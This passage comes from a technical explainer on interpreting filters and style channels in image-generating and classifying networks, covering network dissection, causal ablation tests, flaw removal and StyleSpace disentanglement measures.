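$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of independent examples that are highlighted, marked or both. To cover all 1,825 concepts at once, δ has to be divided by 1,825. At 95% confidence, 1,000 examples then give a margin of 0.07, which is larger than the cut-off for a match, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 14,000. Dissection uses millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels nearly always belong to the same object, so they are worth far fewer independent examples. The formula describes the worst case, and actual errors are usually smaller. Rare concepts suffer most, because few pictures contain them.

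Yan and colleagues suggest drawing many new samples from the pictures, naming the filter from each sample, and reporting a set of names that includes the right one with a chosen probability. For the filter that people called "sofa" and dissection called "ceiling", it might be most honest to report both names.

### Descriptions in words

Newer methods replace the list of concepts with free text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a program that describes each filter in a phrase. Its training data include 8,736 filters from BigGAN, a generator of many kinds of pictures, each described by three people. For a new filter, MILAN collects the 15 pictures with the highest activity and their most active regions, E, and chooses the description d with the highest value of

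$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe these regions with d, and the second measures how common the phrase is for any filter. Suppose "areas of colour" has a probability of 0.12 for these regions and 0.10 in general, while "tops of arched windows" has probabilities of 0.09 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, the values are −1.66 and −1.03, so the more specific phrase scores higher, although it is slightly less likely for these regions.

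MILAN's descriptions of classifier filters matched people's descriptions better than dissection's did, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25 on a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1. When trained on filters from two BigGAN generators, MILAN scored 0.49 and 0.52 on new filters from them, but only 0.34 when trained on classifiers alone. It also makes obvious mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. Because it uses only the 15 pictures in which a filter is most active, it can miss what the filter does in others, as the people who said "sofa" did.

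Another approach keeps IoU but uses segmentation networks that accept any word. For one range of filter activity, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports an IoU of 0.077 with human-made outlines, 0.193 with a segmentation network limited to a fixed list, and 0.189 to 0.276 with five networks that accept any word. Detection accuracy, a separate measure, stayed between 0.36 and 0.39. IoU therefore depends heavily on who or what draws the outlines, so the table filter's 0.34 cannot be compared with a score from another segmentation network.

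Free-text descriptions of filters aren't always better than those from simpler methods. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge descriptions on a representative sample of pictures, not only those that activate a filter most. For two networks that take pictures as input, a method that writes a filter as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, gave better descriptions than recent methods that use language models, and the best overall. Judging one description fully would have cost about $600, so the researchers chose the most informative pictures and corrected for the raters' errors, which affected about 13% of answers. This cut the total cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

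## When does a filter control a feature?

Dissection names a filter after an object that appears where the filter is active. Whether the filter also controls the object is a separate question. A filter controls a feature if changing the filter changes the feature, in the expected direction, in most pictures, and changes little else. That definition breaks down into five tests:

- Off: the feature disappears when the filter outputs zero.
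- On: the feature appears when someone forces the filter to a high output in a picture that lacked it.
- Side effects: other features stay as they were.
- Range: the result holds across pictures, including ones that nobody picked out for the purpose.
- Dose: a larger change to the filter has a larger effect on the feature.

A filter can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose that the brightness of a lamp in a generated kitchen follows the same kind of formula as the earlier three-filter pixel,

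$$L = g \times \min(1, a + b)$$

and that the brightness of a painting on the same wall is simply g. Filters a and b both draw lamps and back each other up. Filter g is a gate: it is on all over the wall, and nothing on the wall is visible without it. A fourth filter, c, has the same activation map as a, but the later layers give it no weight. In a kitchen with a lamp, all four filters output 1. In a kitchen without one, a, b and c output 0 and g still outputs 1.

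| Filter | Turned off in a kitchen with a lamp | Forced on in a kitchen without one | Effect on the painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a backup | Lamp stays, because b draws it | Lamp appears | None |
| g, a gate | Lamp disappears | No lamp, because g was already on | Disappears when g is off |
| c, a companion | Lamp stays | No lamp | None |
| a and b together | Lamp disappears | Lamp appears | None |

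Filters a and c have the same IoU with lamps, but c has no effect on any pixel. The gate has a low IoU because it is active far beyond the lamp, yet it is the only filter whose removal alone deletes the lamp.

The result of the dose test depends on the starting point. Halving the output of filter a changes nothing in a kitchen with a lamp, because filter b compensates. Raising filter a's output from 0 to one half in a kitchen without a lamp produces a lamp at half brightness.

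### Causes with backups

Filter a isn't needed for the lamp, since b would draw it anyway, and it isn't enough for the lamp, since the gate also has to be on. It would still be odd to say that a has nothing to do with the lamp. Mackie (1965) discussed the same problem using a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit was enough to start the fire only together with other conditions, such as flammable material nearby. Those conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit, but the fire could also have started in some other way.

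On this account, a cause is a necessary part of one of several sufficient sets. Philosophers call this an INUS condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Filters a and g together are sufficient for the lamp, and so are b and g. Removing g deletes the lamp because g is necessary in both sets. Removing a does not, because b and g are still sufficient. Filter c is not necessary in either set.

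A filter can cause a feature even if turning the filter off doesn't remove the feature. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified network. When several components each carry enough of a signal to flip a decision, copying any one of them from another input flips it, but removing just one may not.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar case in a trained language model. Removing one unit that separates function words from content words barely changed the model's predictions (by less than 0.001 nats), although the model uses the distinction. Training had spread the distinction over many units, so testing whether it matters means removing it from all of them at once.

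Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak argue in *Lost in translation* (2019) that every node in a large network is an INUS condition, and that damage depends broadly on how many nodes are lost, not necessarily on which ones. They also argue that only a description of all the nodes together would explain the output.

Some filters can back up others, but filters are not all interchangeable. The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the 20 filters that mattered most for ski resorts, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, reduced this to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 instead reduced it only to 77.7%.

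### One number for the off and on tests

In 2018, Bau and colleagues combined the off and on tests in a single score, the average causal effect. For a set of filters U and a class of object c, it is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

$x_i$ is the picture with the filters in U forced on at positions P, and $x_a$ is the picture with those filters set to zero there. Forcing a filter on means setting it to its average output at places where the object is present. The segmentation network's output $s_c$ marks where the object appears, and E averages over random vectors and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the score by the average amount of the object in unaltered pictures, so that rare objects such as doors can be compared with common ones such as trees.

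Suppose that half of all generated kitchens have a lamp. Forcing filter a on puts a lamp in every kitchen. Forcing it off leaves the lamps that b draws, which appear in half of the kitchens, so the effect of a before the division is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gate also scores 0.5, because half of the kitchens have lamps when it is on and none do when it is off. The companion scores 0, and a and b together score 1.

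The score thus identifies the companion, which IoU could not do. But it gives the backup and the gate the same value, although they fail different tests, and it doesn't measure the loss of the painting when the gate is turned off. Reporting the "on" and "off" averages separately would distinguish the backup from the gate, and computing the effect on every other class of object would capture the loss of the painting.

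To find a good set, an experimenter cannot simply try them all, because there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 filters out of 512. Bau and colleagues instead gave each filter u a degree of intervention $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. If $r_u$ is the filter's own output and $k_u$ its "on" value, the altered outputs are

$$\text{off: } (1-\alpha_u)\,r_u \qquad\qquad \text{on: } \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\,r_u$$

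A filter with an output of 8, an "on" value of 12 and a degree of 0.25 becomes 6 in the "off" picture and 9 in the "on" picture. At a degree of 0 it keeps its own output in both. The search then looks for the degrees that minimise

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises large degrees. The search works as follows:

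1. Start each filter at a degree proportional to its IoU with the object, with the best match at 1.
2. Sample pictures and positions. Half of the positions contain the object, and the other half do not but would if every filter were forced on.
3. Move all the degrees a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and keep them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new samples, then keep the 20 highest degrees and set the rest to zero.

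Bau and colleagues added the penalty to find a minimal set, but this kind of penalty does little to keep the number of filters low, because one filter at a degree of 1 adds the same penalty as four filters at 0.5. Cutting the list to 20 limits the set instead.

In a generator of churches, turning off the filters with the highest final degrees removed more trees than turning off the same number of filters with the highest IoU. Ranking by degree was likely to do somewhat better, because the search that sets the degrees maximises nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures. The result still fits the lamp example, where a companion filter can have a high IoU but no effect.

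### Trees, tables and doors

Even filters chosen by IoU can have large effects. In 2020, Bau and colleagues zeroed the 20 filters in layer 4 of the church generator that best matched trees. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and the trees became fewer and smaller. Removing more of the ranked filters removed more trees, so the result passes a dose test for the number of filters, but it doesn't test the effect of varying the strength of a single filter's output.

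Almost half of the tree area survived, so other filters must also produce trees. The buildings looked unchanged, but the evidence is a selection of pictures.

Walls and windows appeared where trees disappeared. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed the parts of the building that the trees were hiding. Alternatively, the later layers may produce a wall only once the tree filters are off, much as the face generator produced closed lips once the teeth filters were off. The first explanation is more likely if the filters that match walls and windows are already active where the tree stands in the unaltered picture.

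In their 2018 experiments on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues removed 20 of the 512 filters in one layer for each of five kinds of object, choosing the filters by causal effect, and measured how much of the object was lost across 1,000 pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

Bau and colleagues argue that chairs are hard to remove from conference rooms because they define that kind of room, the same explanation they give for windows in bedrooms. A simpler possibility is that more than 20 filters draw tables and chairs, so removing 20 would not be enough. The dining-room generator had 31 filters for tables and their parts in a single layer. Removing 40, 60 and then 100 filters would distinguish between the two explanations, provided that removing an equal number of random filters left the room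 intact.

To test whether turning filters on adds a feature, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door filters in the church generator to a fixed high value at a single cell of layer 4. The maps in that layer have 8 × 8 cells, so one cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels of the picture. When the cell was on a building, a door appeared. The intervention was the same everywhere, but the door's size, orientation, material and style matched the building. When the cell was next to an existing door, the intervention produced a larger door.

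In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of a window, and nearly impossible to add in the sky or on trees. They counted the added doors with a segmentation network, which might miss a door floating in the sky because it was trained on ordinary scenes. However, no door is visible in their example of an attempt on a tree either.

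The door filters are therefore part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce a door, and the set would not be enough without them. The set also includes something about the surroundings, just as the lamp filters need the gate. The door filters control whether a door appears in a suitable place, while other filters determine what it looks like.

To trace what happens when the intervention produces no door, Bau and colleagues measured how much it changed every later layer, relative to each filter's usual strength. The small change in layer 4 grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. It affected the last feature layer more near buildings than near trees or sky. The difference therefore arises in the later layers, but Bau and colleagues could not explain how those layers suppress the signal.

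Bau and colleagues also used these filters in a painting program. A user picks an object and brushes over part of a picture, and the program turns on the 20 filters for that object in that area, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing. In one example, adding a dome to a church replaced its steeple. A user would want that, but it also means the dome filters can affect more than domes.

### Removing flaws that nobody has named

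Every experiment so far depends on a segmentation network to count trees or doors, but the experiment with the best controls did not need one. For each of the 512 filters in a layer, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that activated it most. They flagged 20 filters because their pictures had visible flaws. The inspection took about ten minutes. They then set those 20 filters to zero and compared the result with that of zeroing 20 random filters.

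| Filters removed | FID (lower is better) | Share of comparisons in which people preferred the altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged for flaws | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The result shows that the flagged filters help to cause unrealistic pictures, even if nobody can say what each filter draws. Neither the FID nor the human judges used a list of concepts, so a badly fitting label cannot have produced the effect. Removing 20 random filters had no such effect, so the gain depended on which filters were removed.

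The improvement in FID was measured on a selected group of 10,000 pictures in which the flagged filters were highly active. Ordinary pictures would presumably improve less.

The FID can also hide side effects, as overall accuracy did in a classifier experiment. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed a single filter that was active on beds. Accuracy over 365 kinds of scene fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

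Bau and colleagues also found flawed filters automatically. They generated 200,000 pictures and, for each filter, computed the FID of the 10,000 that activated it most. The 20 filters with the worst scores included ten of the 20 that people had flagged. Removing the 20 automatically chosen filters lowered the FID to 27.6, and removing all 30 filters from both lists lowered it to 26.1. The two lists had nearly the same effect, though they share only half their filters. Removing only the ten shared filters would show whether they account for most of the improvement or whether the other filters on the two lists are interchangeable.

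*An Interactive Tuning Method for Generator Networks Trained by GAN* (Zhou and Yamaguchi, 2022) describes a program that lets the user choose which flaw to remove. The user scribbles over an unwanted region, and the program ranks the filters by how active they are there. The user then switches off the top filters until the picture looks right, usually within five minutes. In a StyleGAN2 that had learned watermarks from its training photographs of cats, switching off two filters deleted a watermark, and switching off a third deleted a caption. Watermarks and captions also disappeared from pictures made from other random vectors, which is evidence that the filters' effect extends beyond the edited picture, though only from examples.

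Removing filters often had side effects. Removing the pattern from a bedcover took 20 filters and also changed its colour and wrinkles. In a Progressive GAN for bedrooms, removing filter 349 of layer 2 cleared a stain from a wall. In a different picture, removing filters 349 and 15 to erase an unwanted object also deleted a bedside table and a bed throw, so it would have been wrong to call filter 349 a "stain filter".

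As a remedy, users of Zhou and Yamaguchi's program can mark a second region to protect. Each filter's score then becomes its activity in the unwanted region minus its activity in the protected region, ignoring negative values in the protected region. For example, a filter that scores 5 on the stain and 4 on the table drops to 1, behind a filter that scores 3 and 0. In the bedroom with the missing table, removing a single layer 3 filter chosen with the new ranking deleted the unwanted object and kept the table.

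### Active filters and influential filters

Zhou and Yamaguchi warn that removing the most active filter does not always give the best result, and that users may have to try several of the most active ones. Activity can help narrow down the candidates, but it does not reliably measure how much a filter influences the result.

The clearest demonstration comes from a small network that predicts a chaotic series of numbers. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, used Shapley values to divide each predicted number among the network's 36 nodes. One node's output stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Three other nodes had very similar activity, but one node's contribution closely followed its activity, another's ran opposite to it, and the third's was unrelated to it.

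Fakhar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to what later steps do to a node's output, such as multiplying it by a large weight. Part of it may be specific to this network, which feeds its own predictions back in, so a tiny change at one step can grow over hundreds of steps. A GAN generator runs only once, but changes can still grow within that pass, as the door signal did between layers 4 and 12.

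The size of a filter's weights is not a reliable substitute for its activity. Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation between the average size of a neuron's weights and its Shapley value in networks that read handwritten digits and had about 50 neurons, just enough for the task. The correlation was high in networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

A filter's activity also doesn't show whether the filter raises or lowers a class's score. In the image classifier that *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* analyses, ReLU makes every output zero or positive, but a highly active filter can still lower the score of the class the network chooses. Removing the 2% of filters that contributed most to the class "black widow" sharply reduced accuracy on that spider and hardly affected other classes. Across many classes, fewer filters had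 to be removed to get this effect when they were chosen by contribution rather than by activity.

A filter's activity still helps predict what the filter controls. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from a filter's overlap with named concepts, which of 365 scene classes would be harmed most by removing the filter. It was right for 38.7% of the filters in networks it wasn't trained on, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. So a name based on activity is a good reason to test a filter, but it doesn't replace the test.

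### Hair, teeth and eyes

The hair and teeth groups that Dixit and colleagues named have passed only the off test, and only in example faces. For the on test, one could set the "brown hair" group in a blond face to its average outputs in brown-haired faces. If the hair stays blond, the group may be needed for brown hair but not enough to produce it. The on test for teeth would use a face with a closed mouth. For the dose test, one could turn the "brown hair" group down in steps of a quarter. A gradual change of colour would suggest that the filters add pigment, and a sudden change would suggest that they switch between two colours.

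The eye group has not clearly passed even the off test, because Dixit and colleagues report removing it only together with the teeth group. The first step would be to remove it alone.

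## Can one channel control one attribute?

In StyleGAN2, each style is a number that scales one activation map. An experimenter can raise or lower a style in small steps, which makes the dose test easy to run. Wu and colleagues call the space of all these numbers StyleSpace and each number a style channel. They looked for channels that control a single attribute, such as grey hair or lipstick.

### Scaling a map is different from removing its filter

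A style channel can strengthen or weaken a feature map's pattern, but it can't move the pattern to another part of the image. Setting the channel to zero comes closest to removing the filter, but the two aren't equivalent.

A feature map can feed both the next convolution and the colour layer at its own resolution, and each of these has its own style for the map. If one style is set to zero, the map can still affect the image through the other layer, whereas removing the filter stops it from feeding either.

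Changing one style also changes the weights of every other map, because the convolution divides its weights by their overall size. Karras and colleagues note that a style may amplify a map tenfold or more. Suppose a convolution has 512 incoming maps with equally large kernels, and one style is 10 while the others are 1. Setting the large style to zero raises the weights of the other 511 maps by 9%. The colour layers skip this division, so changing one of their styles doesn't affect the other maps' weights.

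Wu and colleagues mostly moved a channel up or down from its value in a given picture instead of setting it to zero, which keeps small changes within the range that the generator normally produces. Their attempts to edit real photographs show that this range matters. When they searched all 9,088 styles for the combination that best reproduced a photograph, the copy was very accurate, but editing it produced unnatural artefacts. Searching for a vector w instead gave a less accurate copy, but edits to it looked more natural. They suspect that searching all the styles finds combinations that the generator would not produce by itself.

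### Finding channels by where they act

Wu and colleagues first looked for channels that affect only one region of the picture. For each channel, they computed a gradient map, which shows how fast each part of the picture changes as the style changes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a picture and compute its gradient map for every channel on a grid of 32 × 32 cells.
2. Use a segmentation network to label each cell as hair, mouth, clothes or another region.
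3. For each region, select the cells where the channel's gradient is largest, taking as many cells as the region contains, and count how many of them lie inside the region.
4. Convert the count into an overlap coefficient, and record which region has the highest coefficient.

For channel u and region c, the overlap coefficient is

$$OC_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^{d}}$$

Here $G_u$ is the gradient map, $M_c$ is the set of cells in the region, and $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold that selects the right number of cells. Wu and colleagues set d to 2 to favour small regions, because a large overlap with a small region indicates precise localisation.

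Suppose the mouth covers 20 of the 1,024 cells and the hair covers 200. A channel has 14 of its 20 strongest cells on the mouth and 180 of its 200 strongest cells on the hair. Its coefficient is 14/400 = 0.035 for the mouth and 180/40,000 = 0.0045 for the hair, so it counts as a mouth channel in this picture.

Squaring the size also corrects for chance. Two random sets of m cells on a grid of N cells share m²/N cells on average, so the coefficient is proportional to the ratio of the actual overlap to the overlap expected by chance. In the example, that ratio is 36 for the mouth and 4.6 for the hair. The drawback is that even a perfect hair channel scores only 0.005, the same as a channel with two of its 20 strongest cells on the mouth.

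Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure for 1,000 pictures. They called a channel locally active if one region ranked first in most pictures and no other region ranked first more than half as often.

| Model | Locally active channels | Channels that scale activation maps | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | 6,048 | 30.9% | Clothes (34.9%), hair (21%) |
| Bedrooms | 421 | 5,376 | 7.8% | Bed (27.6%) |
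| Cars | 913 | 5,952 | 15.3% | Windows (33.1%), wheels (27.3%) |

Most of these channels belong to the middle layers. None of the face model's 3,040 colour-layer channels passed the test. Changing them at random altered only colours, and at the finest resolutions the colours changed across the entire picture.

The counts depend heavily on how much agreement the test requires. In *StyleAlign*, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021) raised the requirement from 50% to 75% of pictures to reduce noise, and found 260 local channels in eight regions of a face model. Only 34 were for clothes, compared with about 650 in the original count. Many of the 1,871 channels therefore affect their named region in most faces, but not reliably.

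### How many of the local channels mean something?

A channel can affect one region of an image without changing it in a way a person could name. In the face model, Wu and colleagues changed the channels most local to each region and judged by eye whether the results were meaningful.

| Region | Meaningful among the 10 most local channels | Meaningful among the 20 most local channels |
|---|---|---|
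| Eyebrows | 10 | 19 |
| Background | 10 | 15 |
| Hair | 9 | 17 |
| Nose | 7 | 13 |
| Mouth | 7 | 11 |
| Clothes | 6 | 9 |
| Eyes | 5 | 6 |
| Neck | 4 | 7 |
| Ears | 4 | 6 |

Wu and colleagues call these counts subjective and note that several channels may have similar effects, such as changing lip size. Even so, the share of meaningful channels falls quickly with rank, from 62 of 90 for the ten most local channels per region to 41 of 90 for the next ten. The table covers at most 180 channels, so it gives little information about the other 1,700 or so.

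In the best examples, one channel controls a very specific attribute. For instance, separate ear channels change whether the ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring.

### Finding channels from example pictures

The second method starts from an attribute instead of a region. A user supplies pictures that show the attribute, and the method looks for channels whose styles in these pictures consistently differ from the average.

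Each style is first expressed as a distance from its average over all generated pictures, in standard deviations. For channel u, let $\mu_u^e$ be the average of this distance over the examples and $\sigma_u^e$ its spread. The channel's relevance is

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u^e|}{\sigma_u^e}$$

A channel that lies 2 standard deviations above average in the examples, with a spread of 0.5, has a relevance of 4, while one that lies 1 standard deviation above average, with a spread of 1, has a relevance of 1.

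With few examples, some channels will score high by chance. If the styles varied independently and followed a bell curve, the best of 6,048 channels would reach a relevance of about 2 for ten random pictures and about 0.8 for 30. Searching only the channels that are locally active in the right region makes such chance matches less likely. When Wu and colleagues tested this restriction on sideburns, smiles and grey hair with 20 examples, a channel known to control the attribute appeared among the top five more than 92% of the time.

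To find out which attributes have such channels, they started with the 40 attributes labeled in CelebA and dropped 14 that were rare in the generated faces, ambiguous or neutral, such as "attractive" or "no beard". For each of the remaining 26, they took 1,000 strong examples, ranked the channels and checked the top 30 by hand. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 attributes, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel controlled the attribute.

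The manual check is necessary because relevance measures association. Grey-haired people often have wrinkles and glasses, so a set of grey-haired faces also raises the relevance of channels for those attributes.

Black hair and blond hair had the same top channel, number 479 in layer 12, which suggests that "hair lightness" is a better name for it than either colour. Brown hair, which is between them in lightness, had no channel of its own. In the face generator that Dixit and colleagues studied, by contrast, removing one group of filters changed brown hair and removing a separate group changed blond hair.

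Channels rarely matched hairstyles one to one. Eight channels control the fringe and four control a receding hairline, but three channels control both. Whether one channel controls one attribute therefore depends partly on how people divide hairstyles into attributes.

Ten attributes, including "young", "chubby", "big lips" and "high cheekbones", had no channel that changed them alone. Wu and colleagues explain that these attributes occur with other features in the training photographs, as high cheekbones do with smiling and big lips with skin colour. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have their own channels, but making a face look younger means changing several of them at once.

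Failing to find a channel doesn't prove that none exists. The search found no channel for arched or bushy eyebrows, but the gradient method found one for each.

### What do the disentanglement scores measure?

Wu and colleagues also asked whether StyleSpace as a whole separates attributes better than the generator's other inputs, the random vector z and the vector w. They used three scores, known together as DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. *DCI-ES* (2022) restates the definitions:

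- Disentanglement is high if each channel is useful for predicting only one attribute.
- Completeness is high if predicting an attribute takes only one channel.
- Informativeness is high if the channels together predict the attributes accurately.

To compute the scores, a researcher trains a predictor for each attribute and records how important each channel is to it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of channel i's total importance that goes to attribute j, and K the number of attributes. The channel's disentanglement is

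$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\,\log_K P_{ij}$$

A channel's disentanglement score is 1 if all its importance goes to one attribute and 0 if it is spread evenly over all K. The overall score is an average weighted by channel importance. Completeness uses the same formula for each attribute, summing over channels instead of attributes.

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with 40 classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, and for each one used only the faces with the highest and lowest 2% of classifier outputs. In a separate comparison, they gave each of the generator's 18 layers its own random w, which made the pictures look less natural and left only 25 attributes.

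| Comparison | Representation | Numbers per picture | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faces | z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary faces | w | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary faces | Styles | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Separate w per layer | All the w vectors | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Separate w per layer | Styles | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

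StyleSpace's lead over w in ordinary faces may come partly from its size. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common scores could recover the known structure of artificial representations. One representation mixed all the attributes together, so a reliable disentanglement score should have stayed low. Instead, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per attribute to about 0.80 with ten. The face model has 17 dimensions per attribute in w and 293 in StyleSpace.

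The comparison with a separate w for each layer avoids this problem, since both representations have about 9,000 numbers, and StyleSpace still scores higher. However, the pictures in this comparison are less natural, which makes the classifiers less reliable. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues, 2022) omits the comparison for StyleGAN3, the next version of the generator, because the classifiers gave inaccurate results on such pictures. StyleSpace's advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. According to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), an extended set of scores includes one for representation size, which would at least show the difference.

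The disentanglement formula can rank channels in the wrong order. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that a channel should score high if it reflects one attribute well and all others equally poorly, but that the formula penalises such a channel. With 31 attributes, a channel with 70% of its importance on grey hair and 1% on each of the other 30 would score 0.52. A channel with its importance split equally between grey hair and glasses would score 0.80, although it is much less specific.

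*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review, still judges DCI the best all-round choice when random forests serve as the predictors, but warns that it takes the most computation and some expertise to set up. A more important limit here is that DCI is computed without changing any channel, so a high score shows that a channel predicts an attribute, not that it controls it.

Alaluf and colleagues found that StyleSpace again had the highest scores in two versions of StyleGAN3, with a disentanglement of 0.89 when they trained on aligned faces and 0.79 on unaligned ones. *LatentSwap3D* (2022) reports the same advantage for StyleSpace in a generator of three-dimensional faces. Both studies use the same scores as the original work and similar classifiers, so they share its weaknesses.

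### Does changing one attribute change others?

To test control directly, Wu and colleagues changed one attribute and measured what happened to the rest. They call the measure attribute dependency. They take pictures without the target attribute, such as grey hair, and adjust the style until the classifier for grey hair changes its output by a set amount. Then they measure how much the other classifiers' outputs have changed:

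$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here t is the target attribute, $\Delta l_i$ is the size of the change in the classifier's output for attribute i, $\sigma(l_i)$ is the usual spread of that output, and k is the number of other attributes. The output is the raw score before conversion to a probability, because probabilities barely change near 0 or 1.

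A second version, max-AD, uses the largest change in any attribute instead of the average. The two can rank edits differently. An edit that changes 29 attributes by 0.2 and one by 3 has a mean-AD of 0.29 and a max-AD of 3. An edit that changes all 30 by 0.3 has a slightly worse mean-AD, but its max-AD is only 0.3 and it is much less likely to turn the face into a different person's.

Wu and colleagues compared their channels with two earlier methods that change many styles at once. GANSpace finds the main ways the generator's internal vectors vary, and a person then picks out the useful ones. InterFaceGAN learns a boundary between about 10,000 examples with an attribute and 10,000 without, then moves w across it. The comparison covered gender, grey hair and lipstick on 3,000 pictures. Single channels had the lowest mean-AD and max-AD for all three attributes at every strength tested. They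 also changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face-recognition network.

The pictures show the same difference. InterFaceGAN's grey hair came with extra wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick changed the lightness of the face.

Wu and colleagues had already found a controlling channel for 16 attributes, including these three. The comparison therefore shows that single channels are more precise where they exist. For "young" or "chubby", there was no single channel to compare.

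The measure also depends on classifiers that confuse attributes. Wu and colleagues found that the lipstick classifier often missed lipstick on men who were clearly wearing it, and the grey-hair classifier made similar mistakes with women. They therefore measured changes in the classifiers' scores instead of using the yes-or-no answers, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. If a gender classifier reacts to lipstick, a perfect lipstick edit will seem to alter gender too. An edit that makes a face look more feminine can also raise the lipstick score while adding little lipstick.

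To measure one source of error, the researchers regenerated the same faces with the same styles but different random noise, which changes only fine details of the hair, skin and background. The classifiers' outputs shifted slightly, so a difference between methods is meaningful only if it exceeds this shift.

### Do the channels keep their roles?

A channel number does not carry over from one generator to another. Wu, Nitzan and colleagues trained two StyleGAN2 face models from different random starting weights and found 260 local channels in one and 278 in the other. Only five matched in both number and region. The two models did distribute their local channels over the face similarly, with 41 and 44 for the ears and five each for the eyes.

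Channels are much more stable when a second model starts from the first one's weights. After further training on painted portraits, 96 of the 260 channels were still local to the same region, none had moved to another, and the rest no longer passed the test. Training a face model on dogs and then on faces again left 117 channels local to their original regions. In the dog model, 13 channels for human hair had become channels for ears.

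The same study tested whether a channel is tied to a fixed place in the picture, as the alignment of the training faces might suggest. Wu, Nitzan and colleagues continued training a face model on faces shifted to the right, shifted down or turned upside down, and examined five channels in each new model:

| New training faces | Channels that kept their function |
|---|---|
| Shifted 60 pixels to the right | 5 of 5 |
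| Shifted 60 pixels down | 4 of 5 |
| Upside down | 2 of 5 |

The images were 256 pixels on each side, so a 60-pixel shift moved the mouth well away from its original position. A channel that only affected that position would have stopped affecting the mouth. The upside-down result is weaker, and five channels are too few to say how common either outcome is.

Later editing methods usually change several channels, even for one attribute. In *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022), an edit of gender in StyleGAN2 left smiling, age and glasses unchanged only after the method excluded the channels most active for those attributes. The number of channels to exclude was chosen by hand from options between 50 and 250, using 30 examples.

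He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025), in *Generative Fields*, trained a network to transfer the pose and expression of one face to another by changing any of 4,928 styles. For each of ten edits, they listed the 50 channels that changed most. The ten lists together contained only 94 different channels, whereas ten random lists would contain about 480. Pose and expression thus seem to depend on a small, recurring set of channels. But all ten edits started from the same face, and He and colleagues ranked channels by the raw size of the change. A channel whose style always varies widely could appear in every list without being especially important to pose or expression.

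The search from example pictures has also worked beyond human faces. Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, applied it to a StyleGAN2 that generates macaque faces. To find channels for opening the mouth, they changed the method in two ways. They compared each expression with a neutral face, so that the search would pick up the movement and not the animal's general appearance. They also took each channel's average relevance for expressions with the movement, such as yawning and screaming, and subtracted its average for expressions without it, such as blinking, so that a channel that responds to every expression scores close to zero.

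Igaue and colleagues report that specific channels correspond to movements of the mouth and eyes. For each movement, they averaged the values of the top five channels, so the averages don't show whether one channel would be enough. Changing each of the five separately in many monkeys and measuring how far the mouth opens would test this.

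## Is the single filter the right thing to name?

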